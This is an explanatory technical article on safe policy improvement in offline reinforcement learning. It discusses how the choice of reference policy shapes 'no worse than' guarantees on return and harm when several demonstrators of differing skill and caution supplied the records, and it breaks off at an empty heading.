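# Choosing the reference policy for "no worse than" guarantees when demonstrators differ

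## What a "no worse than" guarantee is and why several demonstrators complicate it

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to act from records of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment logs or the trips of a fleet of cars, without letting it try anything out while it learns. Nobody has watched the finished program at work before its release, so whoever has to approve it wants some assurance first. A common assurance is that the program will do no worse than the way people do the job now. Researchers call learning under such an assurance safe policy improvement. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe the typical customer as a manager who will not deploy a new strategy without a guarantee relative to the current one.

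If one policy produced all the records, it is the obvious one to compare the program with. But large collections usually come from many people who differ in skill and caution, so someone has to decide whose behaviour the program must match. The same mathematics can give a strict guarantee or a nearly worthless one, depending on that decision.

### Terms

A state is the situation in which the program has to act. For a program driving a car, the state includes the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the program does in a state. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single trip. Each step earns a numerical reward, and the return is the total reward over the episode. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The value of a policy π, written J(π),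 is its expected return.

The harm rate H(π) is the probability that an episode contains a harmful event, and it is kept separate from return. Occupancy is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It matters because J(π) equals the sum, over all states and actions, of occupancy times average reward. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) uses this identity in its proofs.

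A demonstrator is a person or program whose recorded behaviour is used to learn a policy. The reference policy, usually called the "baseline" in papers, is the policy that the learned one must be no worse than.

### The criterion

The usual form of the guarantee is

P( J(π) ≥ J(reference) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the learned policy, ζ (zeta) is the largest shortfall the designer will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With a reference worth 70, ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the learned policy must be worth at least 68 with probability 95% or more. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call ζ a slack parameter and note that a policy can meet the criterion without improving on the reference.

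*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines the probability as the chance that the learning procedure returns a policy below the floor. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) holds the records fixed and takes the probability over the environments that could have produced them. Neither is the probability that a given episode goes well, because J is an average and a policy that meets the criterion can still do very badly in a single episode. The guarantee also assumes that the world after release behaves like the world in the records.

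Petrik and colleagues compare the new policy with the reference inside the same hypothetical environment and take the worst gap over all environments that fit the records. They showed that comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the reference is stricter than necessary, because the reference can fail that check even against itself.

The tolerance ζ is expensive. Suppose a learner estimates a model of the environment from the records and simply picks the best policy in that model. Laroche and colleagues state how many records of each action in each state suffice for the guarantee:

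8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ )

V is the largest possible return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The paper's first experiment uses a grid of 25 squares with four moves and γ = 0.95. For that grid, with ζ at one tenth of V and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 8.2 million records per state and action. Halving ζ quadruples that number, while making δ ten times smaller adds only 9%.

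Their own method, SPIBB, avoids this by also using the reference where data are scarce. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the records. Where the count falls below a threshold, the learned policy copies the reference's probability for that action, then gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. In practice the threshold can be as low as 7, which Simão and colleagues used in one set of simulations. The theorem's ζ exceeds any possible return there, so the good results are an experimental finding that the proof does not support.

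SPIBB uses the reference policy both as the fallback and as the standard of comparison, so any dangerous behavior the reference has in rare situations carries over to the learned policy. Galesloot and colleagues point out that "safety" in SPIBB means approximate improvement over a policy assumed to be safe, with no bound on the actual danger.

### Harm needs its own inequality

Everything above concerns J. A designer who promises a return no lower than the reference's has promised nothing about harm, unless the reward already includes a penalty big enough to register it. The remedy is a second inequality with its own tolerance:

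P( H(π) ≤ H(reference) + ζ_H ) ≥ 1 − δ

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, with one inequality for each objective and a single δ for all of them together. They tested it on the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The first score gave 100 points for survival and subtracted 100 for death. The second subtracted ten points each time the policy chose a treatment that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in that patient state. The second score is only a rough stand-in for harm, since a rare treatment may be the right one.

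The clinicians' own policy scored about 65 on survival and 13.6 on rare treatments. A learner that pursued only survival scored 98 on survival and 27.6 on rare treatments. The most common practice in 722 of the 750 patient states was to give no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but this learner recommended them in 562 of those states. It would easily have passed a test that compared it with the clinicians on survival alone. When the learner still pursued only survival but also had to do no worse than the clinicians on rare treatments, it scored 66 and 13.4, losing nearly all of the apparent gain in survival.

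These are statistical estimates, and nobody used them to treat a patient. The 98 is probably the least reliable, because its policy relies on treatments that seldom appear in the records. The second inequality also doesn't always reduce performance so much. When the team set the learner to weight common treatments as heavily as survival, the constrained policy scored 87 and 2.5, better than the clinicians on both measures.

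A designer can also cap harm at a fixed number. In *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), the user chooses a risk tolerance α, and the method keeps the expected loss below it, whatever the reference policy's own rate of harm. The method still needs a reference, because it starts from a safe policy, which the paper takes as given, and calibrates on that policy's records.

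### Ana, Ben and Cy

In a hypothetical example, three people have recorded 1,000 episodes of the same task. Each person's share, w, is the fraction of those episodes they supplied.

| Demonstrator | Episodes | Share w | Mean return | Harmful episodes | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 | 0.4 | 60 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Ben | 400 | 0.4 | 70 | 4 | 1.0% |
| Cy | 200 | 0.2 | 90 | 16 | 8.0% |
| All three pooled | 1,000 | 1.0 | 70 | 22 | 2.2% |

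Cy has the highest return of the demonstrators but is by far the most dangerous, with a fifth of the episodes and 73% of the harms. We treat these figures as exact here, although two harms in 400 episodes is weak evidence about Ana.

With a single demonstrator the return to beat is plain. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, observed that no such benchmark existed for several. There are three broad choices:

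- The pooled policy, a single policy that reproduces the combined data, with each demonstrator weighted by share.
- One demonstrator, either the best by return (Cy) or the safest (Ana).
- A candidate set, meaning every reference that the data or the designer leave open, with a promise that holds against all of them.

The next table lists which of the three people's own policies would pass if ζ and ζ_H were zero. In the last row, the candidate set contains only those three policies.

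| Reference | Return must reach | Harm rate may reach | Pass on return alone | Pass on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled policy | 70 | 2.2% | Ben, Cy | Ben |
| Best by return (Cy) | 90 | 8.0% | Cy | Cy |
| Safest (Ana) | 60 | 0.5% | Ana, Ben, Cy | Ana |
| All three at once | 90 | 0.5% | Cy | nobody |

If the pool is the reference, a program that copied Cy exactly would pass a return-only test by 20 points and count as a safe improvement, even though its harm rate would be 8%, while a program that copied Ana would fail. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each harm would put Cy below the pool only if the penalty were more than 345 points, nearly four times Cy's mean return.

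Adding the harm inequality rules Cy out, but the ceiling is still 2.2%, 4.4 times Ana's rate. Over 10,000 episodes, it allows 220 harmful ones where Ana would have had about 50. Most of that allowance comes from Cy, whose behaviour the inequality was supposed to exclude. Ben alone already beats the pooled reference, earning exactly as much with less than half the harm.

The same problem arises beyond the invented example. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider two expert drivers, one who prioritizes speed and one who prioritizes safety. A learner that fits both sets of records drives fast in some states and cautiously in others, and achieves neither aim well. The researchers proved that in some environments another policy beats the one learned from the pooled records on every objective, by a third of the largest possible return, and that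 no amount of data closes the gap.

Using one demonstrator as the reference avoids averaging but requires deciding what "best" means. If Cy is the reference, the guarantee allows an 8% harm rate. If Ana is the reference, the guarantee sets the lowest return floor in the example and the strictest harm ceiling, but the ceiling applies only if harm has its own inequality. If the designer tests only return, Cy's policy passes more easily against Ana than against anyone else, so choosing the safest demonstrator does not improve safety.

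The best reference also need not be a single demonstrator. Cheng and colleagues give an example of two demonstrators with equal, mediocre returns, where switching between them at the right moments is optimal. Their remedy starts from the state-wise best policy, which in each state follows the demonstrator with the highest expected return from there. This reference is more demanding than any individual demonstrator, but it also doesn't account for harm unless someone measures harm separately.

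Using the candidate set, which seems the cautious option, here requires a return of 90 at a harm rate of 0.5%. Some policy might achieve both if Cy's returns come from skill that has little to do with the risks Cy takes. If they come from the risks, no policy can, and the designer must loosen a tolerance or drop a candidate. Weakening the guarantee to "no worse than at least one of them" doesn't help, because Cy is in the set and Cy's policy would pass again.

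### Two reasons for keeping several references open

The first reason is that the demonstrators differ. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, point to driving data from electric vehicles, where skill varies widely, and warn that treating every driver as a perfect expert can make the learned behaviour unsafe. They describe each demonstrator by one unknown number, the probability that a recorded action came from the optimal policy. This suits people who attempt the same thing with unequal success, but not Ana and Cy, who rank in opposite orders on return and on harm. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues assume instead that all demonstrators are fully competent but weigh the objectives differently. Real records presumably contain differences in both skill and priorities.

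The other reason is ignorance. Even a lone demonstrator leaves behind actions and not a policy, and a learner has to estimate the policy from them. Simão and colleagues worked out the cost. Using the estimate in place of the true reference adds to ζ the amount

(2R / (1 − γ)) × √( (3·|X|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ′)) / 2N )

and raises the failure probability from δ to δ + 2δ′. R is the largest reward for one step and N the number of episodes. For 50 states, four actions, 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.05, the added amount is 1.1 times the largest possible return, which makes the guarantee empty. It does shrink as records accumulate, though slowly, halving with every fourfold increase in N.

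Results in simulation were better than the bound guarantees. In a helicopter task with 3,000 recorded steps, SPIBB beat the true reference in 93% of runs when given that reference and in 58% when given a neural network's imitation of it. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 99% and 97%.

Risk assessors at the US Environmental Protection Agency make the same distinction. In EPA (2025), "variability" means the spread that comes from real differences between people, places or times, and "uncertainty" means a lack of precise knowledge. According to EPA guidance, more or better data can reduce uncertainty but can only give a better description of variability.

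What a designer should do with the set depends on whether it reflects real differences between demonstrators or estimation error. With ten times as many episodes, the designer could estimate Ana's, Ben's and Cy's policies precisely, but the policies would still be worth 60, 70 and 90. Someone would then have to choose among them, partly by deciding how much harm is acceptable. A designer who mistakes these differences for noise will average them away and end up back at the pool, with its 2.2%. Treating estimation error as differences between real people instead holds the program to references that nobody followed, when collecting more records would have reduced their number.

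Telling the two apart requires knowing who produced each episode. Thomas and colleagues allow records from several policies, but each episode must come with the policy that generated it. The user picks the floor in their guarantee as a number, so no one has to choose whose behaviour to match. Satija and colleagues do keep harm separate, but they assume one known reference and leave data from "a variety of unknown policies with different qualities" to future work.

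## Proofs for the pooled policy as the reference

A designer with unlabelled recordings cannot tell which demonstrator is best or safest, but can count how often the group took each action in each state. Those frequencies define the pooled policy. Its value is the average of the demonstrators' values, weighted by the number of episodes each person supplied. "No worse than the pool" therefore means no worse than this weighted average.

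### Deriving the average

Write μ_i for the policy of demonstrator i, w_i for that person's share, and d_i(s) for the number of visits i makes to state s in an average episode, with later visits discounted by γ per step. Demonstrator i then takes action a in state s on average d_i(s)·μ_i(a|s) times per episode. An episode drawn at random from the records comes from i with probability w_i. Adding up over the demonstrators and dividing by the group's visits to s gives the pooled policy:

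μ(a|s) = Σ w_i d_i(s) μ_i(a|s) / Σ w_i d_i(s)

A person's influence in a state depends on both their share and how often they go there. Suppose Cy, with a share of 0.2, drives up to a narrow gap once in every episode, while Ana and Ben each do so in one episode out of twenty. Cy then supplies 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%, of the pooled behaviour at the gap. In the risky parts of a task, the pooled behaviour can come almost entirely from the person most willing to enter them.

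To find the value of μ, start from the fact that visits to a state come either from episodes that begin there or from earlier states. With p₀ for the starting probabilities and P for the probability of moving from one state to the next,

d_i(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d_i(s) μ_i(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Multiply each demonstrator's equation by w_i and add them together. If D(s) stands for Σ w_i d_i(s), the definition of μ turns the result into

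D(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ D(s) μ(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The occupancy of μ itself satisfies this same equation, and for γ below 1 the equation has only one solution. So D is the occupancy of μ. A policy's value is its occupancy times average reward, summed over states and actions, which gives

J(μ) = Σ w_i J(μ_i)

For Ana, Ben and Cy this is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 70. Expected harm works the same way if episodes end, γ is 1, and each harmful event counts as one unit of "reward". To get the harm rate, the first harmful event must also end the episode, or the state must record that it has happened. Otherwise an episode with three harms counts three times.

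The derivation also requires that all demonstrators face the same p₀ and P. If Cy drove only at night and the state does not include the hour, the equations no longer add up to an equation for a single policy.

In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) state the identity for any set of weights, which lets them raise the reference by giving better episodes more weight. This addresses a weakness of the pooled policy, which is easy to beat when most of the records are poor. If a novice who averages a score of 10 supplies nine episodes in ten and an expert who averages 90 supplies the rest, the program has to reach only 18. That target depends on how much each person had time to record, rather than on a judgment about what the program should achieve. It is only a minimum, and some models trained on pooled recordings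 outperform the people who made them.

The pool's value is easier to estimate than its policy and takes far less data, because the average recorded return estimates the value directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, 1,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate the value to within 4.3% of the range of possible returns with 95% probability.

### Policies with a memory

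A policy is usually memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. A group of demonstrators doesn't fit this definition because the next action also depends on who is acting, and the earlier part of the episode gives clues about who that is.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that this does not matter for averages. For every policy, however it uses the history of the episode, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy and therefore the same value. The theorem needs no further condition when γ is below 1, but without discounting it needs a technical condition that holds whenever the expected episode length is finite. The result had previously appeared only in unpublished lecture notes. The paper uses it to extend SPIBB's guarantee to data from several sources, such as records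 of patients treated by different doctors under different policies.

People who improve while they record are harder to handle because they carry memory from one episode to the next. If we treat each episode as the work of a separate demonstrator, the theorem still gives a memoryless policy that matches the records. But that policy averages the person's behavior over the whole learning period, so a guarantee relative to it is not a guarantee relative to the person's present skill.

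### Where the equality fails

Suppose two demonstrators have equal shares. In each episode, a demonstrator comes to two forks, one after the other. One demonstrator always goes left, and the other always goes right. An episode succeeds if the two choices match, so both demonstrators always succeed.

If the state at the second fork includes the first choice, the pooled policy also succeeds every time. Only the left-goer reaches the second fork having gone left, so the pooled policy always goes left there, and the same holds for right. A program that follows the pooled policy picks a side at random at the first fork and takes the same side at the second.

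If the state is just "second fork", the pooled policy picks at random again and succeeds half the time, whereas the identity would have given 100%. The occupancies still agree, since each action occurs in half the episodes at each fork. But the last step of the derivation requires success to depend only on the current state and action, and here it doesn't. If a mismatch causes a collision, the program crashes in half its episodes, though neither person ever crashes. With ten forks that must all match, the success rate falls to one in 512.

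The pool must include the relevant history, even though it can omit the demonstrators' names. Unrecorded plans and intentions are likely to cause problems, such as when a driver has already decided to overtake or a doctor is halfway through a course of treatment that the chart does not mention.

The records don't reveal the failure, because every recorded left turn at the second fork led to success, and so did every right turn. A model estimated from these records therefore predicts success for any pair of choices, and more episodes only make that prediction look more certain. An algorithm that picks the best action in that model might choose left at the first fork and right at the second, and fail every time.

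Even with a complete state, the pooled policy preserves only averages. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this in their 2022 paper with a demonstrator who repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose the demonstrator repeats it nine times and stops on the tenth step. A memoryless policy has no record of how many repetitions have passed, so it can only stop with some fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 10%, its episodes last ten steps on average, as the demonstrator's do, but one in eight runs past twenty steps. A machine that overheats after twenty steps would therefore sometimes overheat under this policy, though it never would under the demonstrator.

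With discounting, the equivalent memoryless policy depends on γ. To match the demonstrator's discounted visits at γ = 0.95, the stopping probability must be 7.9%, which makes episodes last 12.7 steps on average. If every step carries the same small risk of harm, this policy matches the demonstrator's discounted return but causes about 27% more harm. No single stopping probability matches both. A designer who discounts return but does not discount harm may therefore need a separate pooled policy for each inequality.

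The usual estimate of the reference divides the number of times an action occurs in a state by the number of visits to that state, which ignores discounting. This makes no difference for a single memoryless demonstrator but biases the estimate for a mixture. The 2022 paper corrects the bias by weighting a record at step t by γ^t.

### Improving on the pool with baseline bootstrapping

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) copies the reference's probability for any action with fewer than N∧ records in a state and gives the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest estimated value. With the pooled policy as the reference, it first estimates a model of the environment from the records, using how often each action in each state led to each next state and the average reward. Starting from the pooled policy, it computes the value of every action in that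 model, applies the copying rule in every state, and repeats both steps with the new policy until it stops changing.

In the original SPIBB paper, Laroche and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the best policy, in the estimated model, among all those that obey the copying rule. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall against the reference is at most

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × log( 2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ ) ) − G

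where G is the learned policy's gain over the reference in the estimated model. The designer chooses N∧. A higher threshold tightens the bound but leaves fewer places in which the program can depart from the reference.

In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) found the all-or-nothing threshold too conservative and replaced it with an error budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives every action an error e that shrinks with the square root of its number of records. It may change any action's probability, but the sizes of the changes in a state, each multiplied by the action's e, can total at most a budget ε. The faster of their two algorithms moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain per unit of error, then repeats this with the next-worst action until the budget runs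 out.

The table shows one improvement step in an invented state with 100 records. The threshold is 25, e is one over the square root of the number of records, and ε is 0.1.

| Action | Reference | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 20 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
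| D | 0.10 | 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average estimated value | 6.1 | | | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

SPIBB keeps action D at 10% even though D looks worst, because ten records are too few to justify a change in either direction. If D is something dangerous that one demonstrator did occasionally, the program will keep doing it at the pool's rate. The relaxed version may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it drops D. The relaxed version has no proof, although Laroche and colleagues found it even safer than the proven version in their tests.

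Soft-SPIBB has a different problem. The proof for the algorithm as people actually run it assumes that the expected error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that this is false in general. In their counterexample, a state has one action, which leads to n end states with equal probability. The records of the first state divide among the end states, so the error there is on average at least √n times larger. With two end states that factor is at least 1.41, but at γ = 0.95 the assumption allows only 1.05. Almost any environment with some randomness contains branching like this.

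A narrower theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues still holds. It bounds the shortfall by εV/(1 − γ), but only for policies whose actions look, on average, at least as good as the reference's in every state of the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues built this requirement into a corrected, provably safe algorithm. They also found that the bounds for the provably safe algorithms become useful only with huge amounts of data.

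### When the reference is itself an estimate

All of these proofs assume that the reference policy is known. With human demonstrators it never is, so Simão and colleagues' 2020 theorem adds an error term for estimating it. They split the learned policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is its shortfall against the estimated reference, which the improvement algorithm's existing guarantee bounds. (For Soft-SPIBB, the theorem therefore inherits the faulty assumption.) The second is the estimated reference's shortfall against the true one.

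The second part of the proof also uses occupancy. Two policies' values can differ by at most R, the largest reward per step, times the total difference between their occupancies. To bound that difference, the proof adds the distance from the true reference to the records and the distance from the records to the estimated reference. A concentration inequality for N independent episodes bounds the first distance. For the second, the paper argues that the estimate can only be closer to the records that produced it than to a fresh set, and reuses the same bound. The two bounds together give the error term stated earlier, which is about 1.1·R/(1 − γ) for 50 states, four actions, 1,000 episodes and δ′ = 0.05.

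If rewards can be negative as well as positive, values run from −R/(1 − γ) to +R/(1 − γ), so the term is 55% of that range. Even if the demonstrators were perfect, the guaranteed minimum value would be slightly below zero.

Reducing the term to 0.1·R/(1 − γ) takes about 122,000 episodes. Accepting a lower confidence level barely reduces this number, because δ′ accounts for only 2% of the quantity under the square root. The number of states matters much more. With 1,000 states instead of 50, the same reduction takes 2.4 million episodes.

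No setting of the algorithm makes the term smaller. Simão and colleagues point out that if one could, someone could take an empty set of records, declare that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of near-optimal performance. Long episodes don't help much either, because N counts episodes, not steps. Later states in an episode depend on earlier ones, so a million steps from ten episodes still give N = 10.

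The bound is a worst case, and results were much better in the same authors' simulations with an estimated reference. Still, it is odd that 1,000 episodes give such a good estimate of the pool's value and such a poor estimate of its policy. The average return measures how well the demonstrators did, but not how well an imperfect copy of them would do, and SPIBB falls back on such a copy when records are scarce.

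### The people in the records or the people they stand for

The concentration inequality assumes that episodes are independent draws from one source. Whether this holds depends on which pool the guarantee uses as its reference. If the pool is the people who made the recordings, weighted by how many episodes each recorded, then N is the number of episodes. If the pool is the population those people came from (as in "no worse than human drivers"), episodes by the same person are not independent evidence, and the number of people matters more than the number of episodes.

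Suppose 20 drivers record 50 trips each. The drivers' average returns have a standard deviation of 10, and each driver's trips have a standard deviation of 20 around that driver's average. The recorded mean estimates these 20 drivers' average with a standard error of √(400/1,000), or 0.6, and the population's average with a standard error of √(100/20 + 400/1,000), or 2.3. Ten times as many trips from the same drivers would lower the second standard error only to 2.2. Forty drivers with 25 trips each would lower it to 1.7.

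The estimated-reference theorem needs the same adjustment. Its proof holds for a population if each person's whole set of episodes counts as one draw, but N then becomes the number of demonstrators, so the theorem requires 122,000 demonstrators instead of 122,000 episodes. This figure is pessimistic because it ignores what extra episodes reveal about a person, but none of the published theorems above gives a better one.

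Unequal shares lower the effective number of contributors, which is usually measured as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. For Ana, Ben and Cy, it is 2.8. A program that provably matched their pool would have matched only three particular people. Claims about "human performance" would need many more demonstrators and some reason to think that those who agreed to be recorded resemble those who did not.

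### Getting by with fewer records

Some of the data that SPIBB's bound requires is needed only because of the way the bound is proved. The factor 2^|X| in the logarithm allows for every action leading to any state, so the required number of records grows in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by replacing each random transition with a chain of yes-or-no steps, which check whether the action led to the first possible state, then, if not, the second, and so on. The intermediate steps carry no reward and no discount, so every policy keeps its value, and estimating a yes-or-no probability takes little data.

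With four actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm falls from 43.6 to 15.7 for 50 states, and from 705 to 21.7 for 1,000. The number of records required falls by the same factors, nearly 3 and more than 30. The rewriting happens only in the proof, so the algorithm is unchanged.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, use knowledge of the environment to reduce the data needed. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. If the designer knows which probabilities are equal, even without knowing their values, records from all those squares can be combined into one estimate. The paper's other practical method removes an action when its best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can guarantee by choosing another action. This works before any records are collected. Each method cut the data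 needed by about two orders of magnitude in some of the test environments and had no effect in others.

Sharing records also means that one wrong estimate affects many states at once. In three of the five environments, some runs performed worse than the reference, and the drops were larger with shared records than with ordinary SPIBB. All the drops stayed within the permitted loss ζ, but this is weak reassurance because ζ was about 2,895 in one environment, a taxi simulation.

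Both papers assume that the reference policy is known. They reduce the data needed to learn the environment, but not the error term for an estimated reference. A slip probability may be the same in every square, but there is no comparable link between what a person does in one state and in another. Estimating the reference from human recordings therefore still takes the 122,000 episodes.

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) have no such term in *Deep SPI* because their reference is the learner's previous policy, which the learner knows exactly. Each update can multiply an action's probability only by a factor close to one, and they prove that, in finite environments and with accurate values, performance never falls from one update to the next. But the learner has to keep acting in the real environment, which someone who has only recordings wants to avoid.

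### A safety rule that does not depend on the pool

Unlike the work above, the 2026 shielding method of Galesloot and colleagues lowers the pool's own rate of harm. It adds a rule about danger that is unrelated to how the demonstrators behaved. The designer supplies lists of unsafe states and target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. The method uses the records to compute an interval for each transition probability. For every action, it then computes the probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable values in the intervals and the safest choices from then on. If the resulting risk exceeds a limit θ, the method bans the action.

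The ban also applies to the reference. The method spreads the reference's probability for banned actions evenly over the permitted ones, then runs SPIBB with this "shielded" reference. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. In the other three environments, shielding helped most when the dataset was small.

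The harm rate can exceed the limit θ, however, because the method judges each action only by its future risk, not by the risks the program has already taken. Suppose an episode offers five risky shortcuts in a row, each with a 15% chance of disaster, and a safe alternative is always available. With θ at 20%, which the team used in three of its four environments, the method allows every shortcut. A program that takes all five has a disaster in 56% of episodes.

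The intervals can also be wide. In an environment with 50 states, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, 100 records of an action leave each of its transition probabilities uncertain by 22 percentage points either way. If no action in a state meets the limit, the software permits the one that comes closest, and the guarantee no longer holds there.

With shielding, the guarantee on return is relative to the shielded reference, a policy that no demonstrator followed and that may earn less than the pooled policy. But the designer could remove Cy's most dangerous actions without knowing which episodes were Cy's, as long as someone can say in advance which states are unsafe.

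## Proofs for the best or safest demonstrator as the reference

A designer sometimes knows how good and how careful each demonstrator is. (Finding this out from records is a separate statistical problem.) The designer can then set a better target than the pooled average, such as Cy's return of 90 or Ana's harm rate of 0.5%. But the records still come from everyone, and only a fifth of the episodes are Cy's. Matching one demonstrator's return using pooled records is fairly easy, but matching a harm rate is harder, because a program that combines everyone's best returns can also combine everyone's risks.

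### The cost of a small share

A learner that has only records can judge a policy only if those records contain the states and actions that the policy leads to. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a coverage coefficient C. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the reference takes an action in a state to how often that action and state appear in the records. C is 1 when the records match the reference's behavior exactly, and infinite when the reference does something that never appears in them.

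With d_i(s,a) for how often demonstrator i takes action a in state s, and D(s,a) for the same frequency in the pooled records,

D(s,a) = Σ w_j d_j(s,a) ≥ w_i d_i(s,a), so d_i(s,a) / D(s,a) ≤ 1/w_i

The inequality holds because the other demonstrators can only add to the total. C is therefore at most 5 for Cy and at most 2.5 for Ana and Ben. It reaches 5 only if Cy does something that the other two never do. Cy drives through the narrow gap in every episode and the others do so in one out of twenty, so the ratio there is 4.2 if all three act alike in the gap.

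Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a "pessimistic" learner falls short of the reference, on average, by at most an amount that grows in proportion to

√( |X|·C / ((1 − γ)⁵·N) )

where N is the number of recorded steps. They state the theorem for the optimal policy but note that any other policy can take its place. With 1/w_i for C, the formula contains N only as w_i·N, which is the number of steps that demonstrator i recorded. The guarantee against Cy is therefore about as strong as if only Cy's 200 episodes existed. Making it as strong as if Cy had recorded everything takes five times the data. No method can avoid this cost in general, since the same paper proves that in the worst case the data needed grows at least in proportion to C − 1, which can be as high as 4 for Cy.

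The theorem assumes a reference that always takes the same action in the same state. People don't always do this, and the same argument can require up to |A| times as many records for a reference that varies its actions.

If the episodes are labeled with the demonstrators' names, the designer could instead copy Cy using only Cy's episodes. The copy will not outperform Cy, but copying may need far fewer records, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N when nearly all the data come from one optimal demonstrator. Without names, the designer can't rely on copying the most common action. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that in one-step problems this works extremely well if the best action makes up more than half of the records, but can fail completely if it makes up less.

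### Pessimistic offline learning

A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average reward tends to choose one that somebody tried once and got lucky with. In an example from the 2021 paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the others give 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. The paper proves that, for any number of records from 500 up, there are problems in which this learner loses nearly 0.3 in reward per decision, even though the best action makes up over 90% of the records.

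The remedy is to subtract a penalty from each action's average, with a larger penalty for actions that have fewer records. For one-step problems with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty for an action with n records is √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2n) ). With four actions and δ = 0.05, an action with a single lucky record scores 1 − 1.59 = −0.59, and the reliable action with 400 records scores 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.42. In longer tasks, the learner subtracts a penalty at every step, working backward from the last step, so an action also scores badly if it leads to states with few records.

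Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a general version of the guarantee. Suppose that every penalty is at least as large as the estimation error it guards against. Then:

- The learned policy's penalized value is no higher than its true value.
- The learned policy has the highest penalized value of all policies, so it scores at least as well as Cy's policy.
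- Cy's penalized value is below Cy's true value by at most twice the penalties along Cy's own path, once for the subtraction and once for the estimation error.

Together these give

J(learned) ≥ J(Cy) − 2 × (expected sum of penalties along Cy's path)

This formula doesn't depend on how well the records cover anyone else's path. The argument also works for every reference at once, so the learner doesn't need to be told that Cy is the best. The next table assumes enough data to match a reference with C = 1 to within 5 points, and the shortfall grows with the square root of C.

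| Reference | Value | Largest possible C | Shortfall | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled policy | 70 | 1 | 5.0 | 65.0 |
| Ana | 60 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 52.1 |
| Ben | 70 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 62.1 |
| Cy | 90 | 5 | 11.2 | 78.8 |

A single learned policy meets all four guarantees, so its return is at least 78.8, the highest of the four. This bound comes from the guarantee against Cy, who supplied a small share of the episodes but has a large enough lead in return to compensate. If Cy had supplied only 2% of the episodes and the others 49% each, the guarantee against Cy would fall to 54.6, and the guarantee against Ben would be the highest, at 62.9.

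Jin and colleagues' theorem holds whatever rule the demonstrators use to choose actions, even if the rule changes from one episode to the next. It therefore covers people who improve while they record. As with the pooled policy, the state must still include everything that affects what happens next, such as the hour if Cy drives only at night.

### How much data the proofs ask for

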